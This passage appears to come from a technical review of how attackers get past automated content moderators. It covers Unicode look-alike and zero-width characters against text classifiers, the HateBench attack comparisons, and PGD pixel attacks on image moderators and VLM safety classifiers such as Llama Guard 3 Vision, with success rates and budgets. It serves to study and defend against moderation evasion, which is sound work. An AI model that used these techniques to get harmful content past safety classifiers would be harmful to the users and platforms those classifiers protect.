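A tokeniser that works on single bytes or characters keeps most of a word intact when a look-alike replaces one letter. In "parrot", the other five bytes stay unchanged and in order. The drawback is that the same text takes more tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which covered 471 gigabytes of text with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 2 but only 100 gigabytes with single bytes.

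With look-alike characters, the byte reader lost 6% of its accuracy and the mBERT version lost 8%, while losses in the byte-fallback group ranged from 3% to 28%. The byte reader is therefore not clearly the most robust. With only 40 base questions in English, a gap of a few points may come from one or two answers. The spread within the byte-fallback group is too wide for that explanation, so other features of a tokeniser must matter too.

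Pixel-based models don't use character codes. Salesky and colleagues render each sentence as a greyscale image, cut it into overlapping vertical slices and compute an embedding from the pixels of each slice. If both versions of "parrot" look identical in the font, they produce the same slices and the same embeddings. A typo changes only the slices that contain it.

However, pixel-based models can be less accurate than conventional ones. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared PIXEL, a pixel-based model, with BERT, a conventional model trained on similar text. On film reviews, a simple classifier on top of the frozen PIXEL encoder reached 66.7% accuracy, against 86.1% for BERT. Retraining the whole encoder raised PIXEL to 85.9% and BERT to 92.3%. Meme classifiers usually keep their encoders frozen, so a pixel-based encoder would be a poor replacement for their current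 text encoder, at least without much more labelled data.

### How a word loses its harmful sense

Suppose a forum bans any mention of parrots, and its automated moderator scores each caption by adding up one learned weight per token. "Parrot" has a weight of 2.4 because nearly every training post that contained it broke the rule. If the other tokens in a caption add −0.4, the total score is 2.0, or a probability of 0.88, and the moderator flags the post.

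With the Cyrillic letter, the model adds the weights of the pieces instead of the weight of 2.4. Those pieces also occur in thousands of harmless words, so training has left their weights near zero. If they add up to 0.1, the score is −0.3 and the probability is 0.43, so the post passes at a threshold of 0.5.

A neural text encoder looks up an embedding for each token, and its layers then combine neighbouring tokens, so it can learn that "dog" followed by "s" means several dogs. But it learns such combinations from examples, and its training data contains hardly any of "parrot" spelled with a Cyrillic letter. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) points out that language models also have no built-in notion of visual similarity, because they treat characters as separate units or give them random initial embeddings. A model can therefore learn to link the Cyrillic letter to its Latin look-alike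 only from training text in which people use one for the other.

When a word is altered, the surrounding words can make up for some of the lost meaning. A model can still infer that a caption about feathers, a cage and endless repetition describes a parrot, even if the word "parrot" is altered. The model's judgment is more likely to flip when most of the meaning depends on one word, and automated attacks tend to find such words. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used a search to test look-alike and invisible characters against a fact-checking model, keeping the edits that most reduced its confidence in the correct answer. These edits were often to names and main verbs.

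The effect of an altered spelling also depends on how common it is. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokeniser trained on web pages full of the typo "teh" may give it a token of its own. A later model can therefore treat an altered spelling as an ordinary word if thousands of people already use it, but not if it is new.

Changing a character can also lose a word's meaning without fragmenting the word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of the 14 models got it wrong. "Weak" is a complete, common token, but it means something else.

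### Four kinds of character change

**Look-alikes** have a different code from the characters they replace but nearly the same shape. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden watermarks in text, counts 36,066 pairs of substitutes from different scripts. Some look-alikes match more closely than others. According to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), the Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that fonts should draw identically and another of characters that people tend to confuse.

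**Symbol substitution** replaces a letter with a visibly different symbol that readers decode, such as 3 for e. Whether a character is a look-alike or a symbol substitution can depend on the font. The digit 1 is almost indistinguishable from a lowercase l in some fonts but obviously a digit in others. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) puts accented letters, foreign letters, digits and brackets into a single category of visual substitution, so a result for "visually similar characters" may cover both look-alikes and symbol substitutions.

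**Invisible characters** add a code to the text but no visible shape. Farsi writers need some of them to control how neighbouring letters join, so a platform can't treat every one as a sign of tampering. Of the 14 tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues examined, 12 pass zero-width characters on to the model and two remove or replace them.

A **misspelling** uses only ordinary letters, in the wrong order or number. The tokeniser's vocabulary includes every character in "doctro" but has no token for the whole string. mBERT's tokeniser splits it into "doc" and "tro", and GPT-4o's splits it into "doct" and "ro".

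These changes can affect the same system in opposite directions, which a single figure for "character attacks" would hide. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, tested programs that detect AI-written text. One of them, Binoculars, caught 79% of unaltered AI-written texts, 78% of misspelled ones, 38% of those with look-alikes and 99% of those with zero-width spaces, which are invisible. Harm moderators have a different task, but an odd token could also raise or lower their scores.

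### Supplied text and drawn text

So far, the model has received the altered word as character codes. When software draws "parrot" into a meme, the image contains only the shapes of the letters.

| Change to "parrot" | Typed into a caption field | Drawn in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic а for Latin a | one code differs | no difference, if the font draws both letters alike |
| Digit 0 for o | one code differs | one shape differs |
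| Zero-width character inside the word | one extra code | normally no difference |
| "parrto" | two codes swap places | two shapes swap places |

If a look-alike character is a perfect match, pictures of the original and altered words are identical pixel for pixel. An OCR program that reads one as "parrot" reads the other the same way, and the image encoder computes the same embedding for both. An edit that defeats a moderator in the caption field can therefore have no effect when the text is part of a meme's image.

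How closely a look-alike character resembles the original depends on the font. If the font lacks the Cyrillic letter, the software takes it from another font, and the word may look slightly uneven. The same caption can also look different on two devices.

In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) replaced every letter they could in an English passage with a look-alike. Nearly all the character codes changed, but the passage looked almost the same when drawn. When they tested models on passages with a tenth of the letters replaced, their own pixel-based models kept 54% to 83% of their original accuracy, while conventional models kept 26% to 56%.

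The comparison favours the pixel-based models, since Hu and colleagues used only substitutes that look convincing in the models' own fonts. Even so, these models lost between 17% and 46% of their accuracy on passages that look nearly unchanged, so small differences in shape were evidently enough to cause errors. Accuracy also fell sharply with look-alikes from fonts not used in training. The figures don't carry over to a VLM that judges memes, because the models tested were language models that answered questions and completed passages.

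The remaining changes in the table do reach a moderator through the picture. An OCR program may copy the zero in "parr0t", in which case the text encoder receives the same string as if someone had typed it. The program may also correct the zero to an o, or misread an o as a zero in an unaltered caption. A VLM that reads the picture directly has no separate transcription step, so it may recognise the word as a whole or miss it.

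An attacker can alter the pixels of text drawn in an image, which doesn't affect a caption that the platform already has as characters. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) made tiny changes to pictures of text so that an OCR program returned different words. Text classifiers that relied on the OCR output then also made errors, because their decisions can depend on a few words.

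### When a comparison exposes the edit

A platform that receives a typed caption can draw it in a standard font, run OCR on the image and compare the output with the original characters. For "parrot" with a Cyrillic а, the OCR program would probably return six Latin letters, because modern OCR recognises sequences rather than isolated characters, and a lone Cyrillic letter in an English word is an unlikely reading. The two strings would then differ only at the altered letter. The comparison would also reveal a zero-width character, because it would be missing from the OCR output.

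Such a mismatch can occur without tampering. An OCR program set up for English may return Latin letters for a genuine Russian caption, and a Farsi caption would lose its joining characters. Ordinary OCR errors also produce mismatches. It may be more useful to run the moderator on both strings and review only the posts where its decisions differ.

The comparison does not detect changes that people can see. If OCR works correctly, it reads "parr0t" and "parrto" exactly as the user typed them, so its output matches the typed text and contains the same errors.

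Many memes have no separate caption, so the platform has no second copy of the words to check against the image. A perfect look-alike doesn't change what a model reads from the image, but a visible change or a pixel perturbation can. The platform can still compare an OCR transcript with a VLM's reading of the same image, although both may misread a badly distorted letter.

A caption field doesn't always help either. If someone posts the skunk picture under the caption "Monday mood", they intend the caption to differ from the words printed on the picture. Rendering the caption as an image and reading it back can reveal a look-alike character in "Monday mood", but it provides no second copy of "love the way you smell today" to check the printed words against.

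## Experiments on altered text

An odd character can break a word into unfamiliar pieces without changing a moderation model's decision. Researchers measure how often the decision does change by altering only the characters in posts the model has already judged and submitting them again. The drop in performance ranges from almost nothing to almost total failure. It depends heavily on the model's training data and on whether someone replaces letters at random or searches for the ones that affect the decision.

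### Letters replaced at random

Steffen Eger and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*. For each character in a text, their program substitutes a similar one with probability p. It needs no information about the model. In the main tests, the substitutes were characters whose official Unicode description names the same letter, such as accented forms, so readers could often see the change.

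The damage varied by task. With 10% of the characters replaced, a program that converts spelling to pronunciation performed 40% worse. With 40% replaced, programs that label parts of speech fell below 60% of their original accuracy. A toxic comment classifier, trained on 149,000 comments in six categories such as insults and threats, was affected least. It lost 30% of its original score only with 90% of the characters replaced.

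That is worse than it sounds because the score was AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5. A perfect classifier that lost 30% would fall to 0.7, three-fifths of the way to guessing. AUROC also measures only how toxic comments rank against harmless ones. Suppose a moderator scores every toxic comment at 0.9 and every harmless one at 0.3, and altered spelling lowers these scores to 0.4 and 0.1. AUROC is still perfect, but at a threshold of 0.5 every toxic comment now passes.

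A second analysis is closer to what a moderator does. With 10% of the characters replaced, 24.1% of toxic comments got a lower total score across the six categories, while only 3.2% of harmless comments got a higher one. This imbalance makes sense because breaking up a word is more likely to remove a sign of harm than to create one. Eger and colleagues counted any drop as a success, even if the comment stayed above a moderator's threshold, so the share of toxic comments that would pass as harmless may well be smaller than 24.1%.

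The effect depended heavily on which word the program altered. In one comment, an accent in a slur lowered the total score from 3.29 to 0.11. In another, an accent on the word "he" barely changed the score (3.26 before, 3.39 after). Eger and colleagues also listed 20 offensive words and found that 55% of successful attacks had altered at least one of them. That percentage is hard to interpret without the same figure for failed attacks.

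### Letters chosen to change the score

A 60-character caption on the forum that bans parrots might mention "parrot" once. Replacing one character at random has a 6 in 60, or 10%, chance of altering the banned word. Someone who knows which word matters can alter it every time. Someone replacing characters at random would need to replace each one with a probability of 30% to have an 88% chance of altering it.

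An attacker who doesn't know which word affects the score can find out by submitting variants of a text and watching how the score changes. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) automated this black-box method with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most damaging variants, then alters and recombines them. The edits include look-alike characters, invisible characters, and control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. The displayed text looks the same or nearly the same after these edits.

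Boucher and colleagues report that a single edit can significantly reduce a model's performance and that three can make most models useless. They tested eight models on toxicity detection, translation and three other tasks, and also attacked commercial services. When they replaced one "a" in "paypal" with the look-alike Cyrillic "а", Google Translate's Russian output was the word for "father".

In one example, the attack lowered a classifier's toxicity score for a short insult from 96.8% to 8.2%. It added five letters, each followed by a control character that deletes it on the screen, so the classifier received misspelled words while readers saw the original sentence. This example tests deletion characters rather than look-alike characters, and a single example can't show how often scores fall this far.

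*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several later attacks that also greatly reduced the accuracy of harm classifiers. In one, a 2024 experiment by Aggarwal and Vishwakarma, look-alike and zero-width characters reduced the accuracy of a hate speech classifier built on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, from 91.8% to 13.1%. Posts that the classifier had misjudged before the attack count as errors in the second figure, so the attack reversed about 86% of its correct decisions. If hateful and harmless posts were about equally common, guessing would have been right about half the time. Accuracy far below that suggests that the attack looked for a damaging edit to each post.

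### HateBench

The ALBERT experiment gives a single combined figure for the two kinds of character change. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared several attacks on the same posts and checked whether the altered posts were still hateful. They had six language models write about 34 identity groups and labelled 7,838 of the resulting texts by hand. For the attacks, they drew 120 hateful texts flagged by all three moderators: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service and TweetHate, an open classifier that uses RoBERTa. The attacks had black-box access, receiving only each moderator's label and score.

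Four of the five attacks look for the parts of the text that most affect the score, then alter words there until the label changes. DeepWordBug misspells the words by swapping, replacing, adding or deleting letters. TextBugger uses typos or synonyms, while PWWS and TextFooler replace whole words with others of similar meaning. The fifth attack uses a language model to paraphrase the entire post.

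The table gives each attack's success rate, the share of attacked posts that the moderator then labelled as not hateful. The figure in brackets is the share of altered posts that annotators still considered hateful towards the same group.

| Attack | What changes | Perspective | OpenAI Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | letters | 78.2% (76.0%) | 72.8% (87.5%) | 75.8% (81.0%) |
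| TextBugger | letters or words | 84.9% (84.6%) | 83.3% (88.5%) | 78.3% (100.0%) |
| PWWS | words | 93.3% (71.4%) | 90.3% (83.3%) | 88.3% (76.9%) |
| TextFooler | words | 96.6% (73.3%) | 97.4% (92.6%) | 97.5% (85.7%) |
| Paraphrase | whole post | 82.4% (34.8%) | 93.9% (44.4%) | 83.3% (39.1%) |

Three of the study's own authors judged 30 posts for each combination of attack and moderator, 450 in all. For every attack except paraphrase, they found that between 71.4% and 100% of the altered posts stayed hateful. These percentages probably cover only the posts that got past the moderator, because a rate of 76.0% is impossible with 30 posts but fits 19 out of 25. With samples that small, one post changes a rate by about four percentage points.

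If an altered post is no longer hateful, its new label is correct and does not count as a flip. Multiplying the two figures in each cell gives a rough estimate of the share of original posts that evaded moderation with their meaning intact. For DeepWordBug, this estimate is 59% against Perspective, 64% against OpenAI's service and 61% against TweetHate. Paraphrasing has a higher raw success rate than DeepWordBug against all three moderators, but its estimates are only 29% to 42%.

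Attacks on individual words sometimes removed the hate from a post, mainly by changing the words for the targeted group. Shen and colleagues therefore reran TextFooler without letting it alter those words. Its success rates fell to between 85.2% and 95.5%, but at least 95.4% of the altered posts stayed hateful. By the same multiplication, the restricted version got 81% of the posts past Perspective with their meaning intact, compared with 71% for the original. It also did better against the other two moderators, so an attack with a lower success rate can do more harm.

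HateBench doesn't isolate the effect of look-alike characters. DeepWordBug produces visible misspellings, and a moderator may handle a missing letter quite differently from a Cyrillic look-alike. The test posts were also written by language models, and the moderators generally judged such text more accurately than posts by people. Perspective's macro-F1 was 0.82 on model-written texts and 0.68 on human-written ones.

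The attacks also needed a lot of feedback. DeepWordBug averaged 82 to 126 queries per post, depending on the moderator, and TextFooler averaged 207 to 329. Someone who learns only whether a post stays up gets less feedback and may run into posting limits.

Shen and colleagues also tested transfer by training classifiers to imitate each moderator, running TextFooler against these copies and submitting the altered texts to the real moderators. Success rates dropped from about 97% to between 21% and 50%. The study counts this as one query per post, which excludes the roughly 5,800 texts the moderator labelled to train each copy. A copy of TweetHate trained on 100 labelled texts still gave a success rate of 23%.

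### How many characters it takes

HateBench reports how many words an attack changed, not how many characters. DeepWordBug altered about 13% of the words, or six or seven in a post of the dataset's median length of 50 words. If each of those words had one wrong letter, only about 2% of the characters would have changed. In the random test by Eger and colleagues, replacing 10% of the characters lowered the scores of a quarter of the toxic comments.

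The search for important words may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different classifiers and posts and defined success differently. A fair comparison would test the same moderator on the same posts with equal numbers of random and chosen edits, but HateBench has no random edits.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* measured how the loss grows with the number of look-alike characters. It tested a RoBERTa detector of AI-written text, which is a different task from moderation.

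| Characters replaced | Average number per text | AI-written texts missed | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 5% | 15 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 30 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 15% | 45 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 60 | 41% | 0.59 |
| 30% | 89 | 41% | 0.58 |

Most of the loss had occurred by the time look-alikes replaced 10% of the characters, and the curve was almost flat after 15%. There, the average score nearly equals the share of texts still detected, 59%. That would happen if the detector scored the detected texts close to 1 and the missed ones close to 0. Adding more look-alikes then made little difference to either group.

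There is no reason to expect a harm moderator to have the same ceiling. The toxicity classifier in the 2019 test behaved almost the opposite way, and its loss reached 30% only near the end of the scale. A figure such as "41% evasion" means little unless the reader also knows what share of the characters the attacker changed and how the attacker chose them.

### Two comparisons from the detection of AI-written text

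Detectors of AI-written text look for statistical traces of how a text was produced, while harm moderators judge its meaning. The detectors are still a useful comparison because researchers have run many of them on the same altered texts. Nine teams entered 23 detectors in the 2025 competition that Dugan and colleagues organised. The organisers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written texts, then measured how many AI-written texts it caught.

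Look-alike characters were the hardest alteration to handle. On average, the entries and the organisers' baseline detectors caught 49.2% of texts with look-alikes, 60.6% of paraphrased texts and 66.8% of misspelled ones. But Dugan and colleagues applied every look-alike substitution available and only 20% of the possible misspellings, so the larger number of changes may explain part of the gap.

Results also varied widely around the average. The best entry, from the company Leidos, caught 97.3% of texts with look-alike characters, while a detector from another team caught 3.0%. All teams had the code that produced the alterations and could train on its output, so the high score shows how well a detector can handle a known alteration but is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

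*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) presents a detector that measures how predictable a text is to a small language model, shuffles the text's sentences and measures again. The detector missed 0.6% of AI-written texts containing look-alike characters, while two other detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, each missed 97.9%.

The new detector missed 3.1% of unaltered AI-written texts, so look-alike characters seem to have made the texts easier to catch. One possible explanation is that the detector tends to label any text with unusual characters as AI-written. La Cava and Tagarelli altered only the AI-written texts, so their false-positive rate of almost zero doesn't cover people who write with unusual characters. A harm moderator with the same tendency would block harmless posts written in decorative letters.

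Binoculars also performed differently in the two studies, although both used the same collection of texts. It missed 62% of texts with look-alike characters in the competition and 97.9% in the later test. The later test used a stricter threshold, wrongly flagging about 1% of human-written texts, against 5% in the competition. A stricter threshold also misses more AI-written texts, which probably explains some of the difference.

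### The tokeniser and the training data

The competition results suggest that training can make up for much of the damage that look-alikes do to a word's tokens. Leidos entered four versions of the same small RoBERTa model, trained with different labels and class weights, which caught 86.1%, 93.6%, 94.7% and 97.3% of texts with look-alikes. An older OpenAI detector that also uses RoBERTa's tokeniser caught 21.3%, but it was trained on output from GPT-2, a much earlier language model, and caught only 55.7% of unaltered texts. Fast-DetectGPT and the detector by La Cava and Tagarelli also share a tokeniser, since both use the language model GPT-Neo, yet one missed nearly every text with look-alikes and the other almost none.

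The 2019 experiment supports the idea that the models had learned little about shape. Losses were almost the same whether the substitutes varied widely or were a single accented form of each letter, although people found the accented forms much easier to read.

*Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) trained ByT5, a language model that reads text byte by byte, on people's judgments of whether altered text was legible. ByT5 reached an F1 of 0.89 without receiving any images, and the paper suggests that the model's earlier training on bytes had already taught it something about which characters look alike. For moderation, *Perturbations in the Wild* reports that a BERT classifier trained on spellings people had used in toxic posts handled such spellings better than Perspective did.

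The moderators in these tests judged text alone. A VLM also has the picture, which may help it guess a damaged word. Reading words from pixels avoids the altered character codes, but small visual changes to the text can still cause errors. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, made such changes with Unicode's combining marks, which add accents and similar signs to letters. The marks caused errors in models that read text as an image, even though these models had withstood many earlier attacks.

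## Experiments on images altered with access to the model

An attacker who has a moderator's weights can run PGD directly against its score. Two teams did this to image moderators in 2024. One found that small image classifiers failed on almost every picture, and the other raised the share of harmful prompts that a specialised VLM let through from 21% to 70%. Those models are now old, but a 2026 test that included newer moderators found similar weaknesses.

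### Seven classifiers with the same budget

Qu and colleagues built their benchmark, UnsafeBench, from about 10,000 real-world and AI-generated images. Three members of the team labelled each image safe or unsafe, using 11 categories such as violence, harassment and spam. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance), so some of the labels are debatable.

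For the robustness test, Qu and colleagues attacked seven classifiers. Q16, MultiHeaded, Stable Diffusion's safety checker and LAION's filter all judge an image from its CLIP embedding. NudeNet, trained on about 160,000 images, doesn't use CLIP. LLaVA and InstructBLIP are general VLMs prompted to classify the image. Because VLMs sometimes answer in long sentences, a separate language model sorted their answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

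For each classifier, the team drew three random samples of 500 images that the classifier had judged correctly. They limited the perturbation to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5/255, which is less than a third of the common 8/255. Within this limit, they tested random Gaussian noise and three gradient-based attacks: the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and PGD and DeepFool with up to 100 steps. At each step, DeepFool estimates the shortest route to the decision boundary.

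The table gives the robust accuracy on real-world images.

| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 70.7% | 0.1% | 32.1% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 100% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| LAION's filter | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
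| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% |

Random noise flipped almost no decisions, as the calculation for the linear moderator would predict. LLaVA was a partial exception, changing its answer on 5.5% of the images. A second run on the unaltered images would show whether the noise caused these changes or whether LLaVA's answers vary between runs anyway. With the same budget as the noise, PGD flipped at least 99.8% of every small classifier's decisions.

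Qu and colleagues summarise each classifier by averaging all four columns, which makes the small classifiers look more robust than they are. Excluding the random noise column lowers Q16's average from 41.7% to 22.3% and NudeNet's from 29.9% to 6.6%. Even an average over the three attacks overstates robustness, because an attacker can use the one that works best. Under the most effective attack on each classifier, the small classifiers keep at most 0.2% of their correct decisions, InstructBLIP 16.3% and LLaVA 45.8%. An attacker who tried all three on every image might do better, if the attacks succeed on different images.

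These percentages count both safe images that the classifier starts to flag and unsafe images that it starts to pass, so the table doesn't show how much the miss rate rose. The classifiers were also tested on different sets of images. NudeNet's set of AI-generated images was probably smaller than 500, because its robust accuracy under PGD was 0.3% in all three samples. That would be 1.5 images out of 500, whereas one image out of about 330 would fit.

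Most classifiers were easier to attack on AI-generated images than on real-world ones. Under FGSM, Q16's robust accuracy was 49.7% on real-world images and 31.3% on AI-generated ones, while that of Stable Diffusion's checker was 60.3% and 35.3%. Qu and colleagues found that the classifiers they examined tended to be less confident about AI-generated images, which puts these images closer to the decision boundary. The same perturbation budget also raised the loss more on AI-generated images. InstructBLIP was the exception, with higher average robust accuracy on AI-generated images.

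### Did the VLMs resist better, or did the attack suit them less?

Qu and colleagues attribute the VLMs' higher scores to large pre-trained models, which they consider a better basis for a moderator than a small network trained from scratch. The FGSM results fit this explanation. NudeNet kept 10.5% of its correct decisions, the four classifiers that use CLIP kept 50% to 71%, and the two VLMs kept 62% and 78%. The PGD results don't fit, because CLIP's pre-training gave those four classifiers almost no protection. LLaVA also uses a CLIP encoder, so its advantage can't come from that kind of pre-training alone.

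Part of the explanation may be that the attacks were less suited to the VLMs. A small classifier produces a score that the attack can push directly in the wrong direction. The same approach could make a VLM write something unrelated to safety, so Qu and colleagues chose a target answer for each image, such as "unsafe" for a safe one, and searched for pixel changes that made the VLM more likely to write it. The search stopped once the separate language model classified the VLM's answer as the opposite verdict. However, a perturbation can make the target wording more likely without changing the verdict.

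Two comparisons in the table suggest that PGD was far from finding the worst perturbations for the VLMs. First, DeepFool was much more effective than PGD on the VLMs with the same budget, so PGD missed damaging perturbations within that budget. On the small classifiers, PGD was much more effective than DeepFool. Second, PGD's extra steps made little difference on the VLMs. LLaVA's robust accuracy was 78.4% after the single FGSM step and 71.2% after 100 PGD steps, while Q16's fell from 49.7% to 0.2%.

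The VLMs held up better against this set of attacks, but how much better is uncertain. The figures apply only to the released versions of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. A version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues retrained on their own images withstood the attacks far better.

### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Llama Guard 3 Vision is an 11-billion-parameter VLM that Meta trained to moderate conversations with a chatbot. It can judge either the user's message, including any picture (prompt classification), or the chatbot's reply, with the message and picture as context (response classification).

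Chi and colleagues took 100 harmful conversations that included an image and changed only the image's pixels. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to make the verdict "safe" as likely as possible, running it for up to 100 steps and stopping as soon as the attack succeeded. The attacker had the model's weights and knew the chatbot's reply. The table gives the share of harmful conversations that the moderator judged safe, with 95% intervals in brackets, calculated for this report with Wilson's method. The intervals are wide because there were only 100 conversations.

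| Budget | Harmful prompts passed | Harmful responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% (14–30%) | 6% (3–12%) |
| 8/255 | 70% (60–78%) | 22% (15–31%) |
| 128/255 | 82% (73–88%) | 27% (19–36%) |
| 255/255 | 82% (73–88%) | 27% (19–36%) |

Each row covers the same 100 conversations, so the change between rows is more certain than it looks from their separate intervals. At 8/255, the attack got another 49 prompts (interval 39 to 59) and another 16 responses (interval 10 to 24) past the moderator. Both increases are much larger than expected from chance.

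The intervals don't show whether the 100 conversations were typical. On the full internal test set, the moderator's recall for harmful prompts was 62.3%, so it missed about 38% of them before any attack. It missed only 21% in the robustness test, which suggests those prompts were easier than average.

With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the picture with any other picture. The moderator still flagged 18% of the prompts. The typed words may have been enough to reveal the harm in some of these, and the search may also have missed pictures that would have worked.

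The search at 8/255 was coarse. Chi and colleagues used a step of 0.1, which is 25.5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the budgets imply. Because that is more than three times the budget, every step overshoots, and the projection returns each pixel value to the edge of its allowed range. The search can therefore only switch a value between 8 above and 8 below the original. Smaller steps might have found more flips, so the true worst case at 8/255 could be higher than 70%.

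Chi and colleagues describe their results as a reasonable upper bound on the moderator's weakness in practice. This may be true, because the test assumed an attacker who knows both the weights and the reply, and few real attackers would. A stronger search would raise the figure for an attacker who does know both.

### Why the response is harder to attack through the picture

When Llama Guard 3 Vision judges a response, the harm is in the chatbot's words, which the attacker can't change by altering pixels. Chi and colleagues say the success rate is lower because the moderator's judgment depends mainly on the response and is largely unaffected by changes to the prompt.

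Their experiment with text supports this. On another 100 harmful conversations, without images, they used a gradient-guided search called GCG to find a string of characters to add to the text. When they added the string to the user's prompt, the share of harmful responses that passed rose from 16% to 30%. When they added it to the response itself, the share rose to 75%. That is about as high as the 72% for attacks on prompt classification, so response classification is more robust only when the attacker can't alter the response.

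Prompts are also harder to judge in the first place. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects. The right label depends on which object the user means, and the words alone don't identify it. A moderator that has to rely so heavily on the picture is easier to mislead by changing it.

A meme resembles a prompt in that the person who posts it chooses both the image and the words, and the harm may depend on the combination. The 70% figure is therefore more relevant to memes than the 22% figure. It is only a rough guide, though, because Chi and colleagues tested chatbot conversations and advise against using the model to classify images alone.

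### Why the two studies don't give a ranking

The two sets of results may not be directly comparable. Qu and colleagues' counting rule would include only the 79 harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 Vision caught before the attack. The model still caught 30 of them at 8/255, so its robust accuracy would be 38%, compared with 71.2% for LLaVA under PGD. If the results were comparable, they would suggest that a general VLM resists attacks better than one trained for moderation.

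The two models' results still aren't comparable after this correction. Llama Guard 3 Vision was attacked with more than three times the budget, and its test items were all harmful, while LLaVA's included safe images that the attack tried to get flagged. LLaVA judged images alone, while Llama Guard 3 Vision judged them together with a user's message. PGD also wasn't the most damaging attack on LLaVA, and Chi and colleagues didn't try DeepFool. A fair ranking would require the same images, budget and attacks for both models.

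### Newer moderators

A claim that a new moderator is "robust" may have nothing to do with pixel changes. The title of *ShieldGemma 2* uses the word, and the paper describes training on "adversarial" images, which are generated pictures designed to cause mistakes in borderline cases. Training on them raised F1 by two to three points for dangerous content and violence. This gain is useful evidence about difficult content, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a PGD attack.

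In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested small pixel changes on Llama Guard 3 Vision and three other open moderators. Their attack made moderators flag harmless pictures, the goal that Chi and colleagues had dismissed. Shi and colleagues argue that someone could spread altered pictures of pets or landscapes online, causing a service to refuse requests from people who had innocently downloaded them.

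Such an attacker doesn't know what a user will type alongside the picture, so the researchers measured success with the questions used during the search and with new, realistic requests about each picture. The table gives the share of harmless pictures flagged in a sample of 100 from one of their two datasets.

| Moderator | Known questions, 8/255 | New requests, 8/255 | New requests, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
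| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 98.4% | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 96.7% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 94.8% | 80.6% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 92.5% | 70.4% | 75.6% |

Before the attack, the moderators flagged almost none of these pictures, partly because the researchers kept only pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified as safe and replaced any question that caused a false alarm. The figures therefore measure the attack's effect on content that the moderators had classified correctly.

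With pixel changes limited to 8/255, changing the accompanying text lowered the attacks' success rates by 14 to 22 points. Doubling the limit raised them by only two to five points. For these attacks, not knowing the text was a bigger obstacle than the limit on pixel changes. But the text didn't protect the moderators much, because most of the harmless pictures were still flagged when paired with requests that the search had never used.

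ShieldVLM, which reasons about the picture and text together before it gives a verdict, had the lowest rate, but at 70% it is still hardly robust. The next moderator's rate was about seven points higher. With 100 pictures, a rate of 78% has a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 85%, so the difference could easily be chance.

Both studies tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, and its decisions seem easier to reverse on harmless pictures than on harmful prompts. At 8/255, the attack by Chi and colleagues reversed 62% of the correct decisions on harmful prompts, while the later attack reversed 78% on harmless pictures. However, the later attack ran for 2,000 steps instead of 100, which may account for the whole difference. Neither study tested the model's successor, Llama Guard 4.

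### Transfer to other and commercial models

Shi and colleagues also tested each moderator on the images they had altered to fool the others. These attacks worked 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, compared with 76% to 86% when the images were shown to the moderator they were made for. The researchers attribute the gap to the moderators' different image encoders, but they didn't test a pair chosen for having the same encoder. The attack also wasn't designed to transfer between moderators. Shi and colleagues considered low transfer an advantage for the attacker, because the attacker might be a rival company that wants its own moderator to keep working.

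Evidence on commercial VLMs is similar but limited. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimised changes raised open models' safety scores far more than random noise did. The effect transferred very little to two commercial models, which were tested only on image quality.

Some of a closed moderator's decisions flip without any optimisation, so low transfer doesn't make it stable. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial moderation services in *Old Tricks, New Models*, using simple edits that require no access to a model. For each service, they counted only images that it had flagged before the edit, so ordinary misses don't inflate the result. They tried three fixed colour changes on sexually explicit images. Fewer than 10% of the flagged images then passed in eight of the nine combinations of service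 and colour change, and 44% passed in the ninth.

People can easily see a colour change, even if they still recognise the content, so these results can't be compared with success rates for changes of 8/255. Alecci and colleagues chose simple edits partly because earlier work, some of it their own, had found that optimised perturbations transfer less well when the attacker's model differs from the target in design or training data. Attackers usually face this mismatch with a commercial service, because its operator may not disclose either.

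### From a worst case to a frequency

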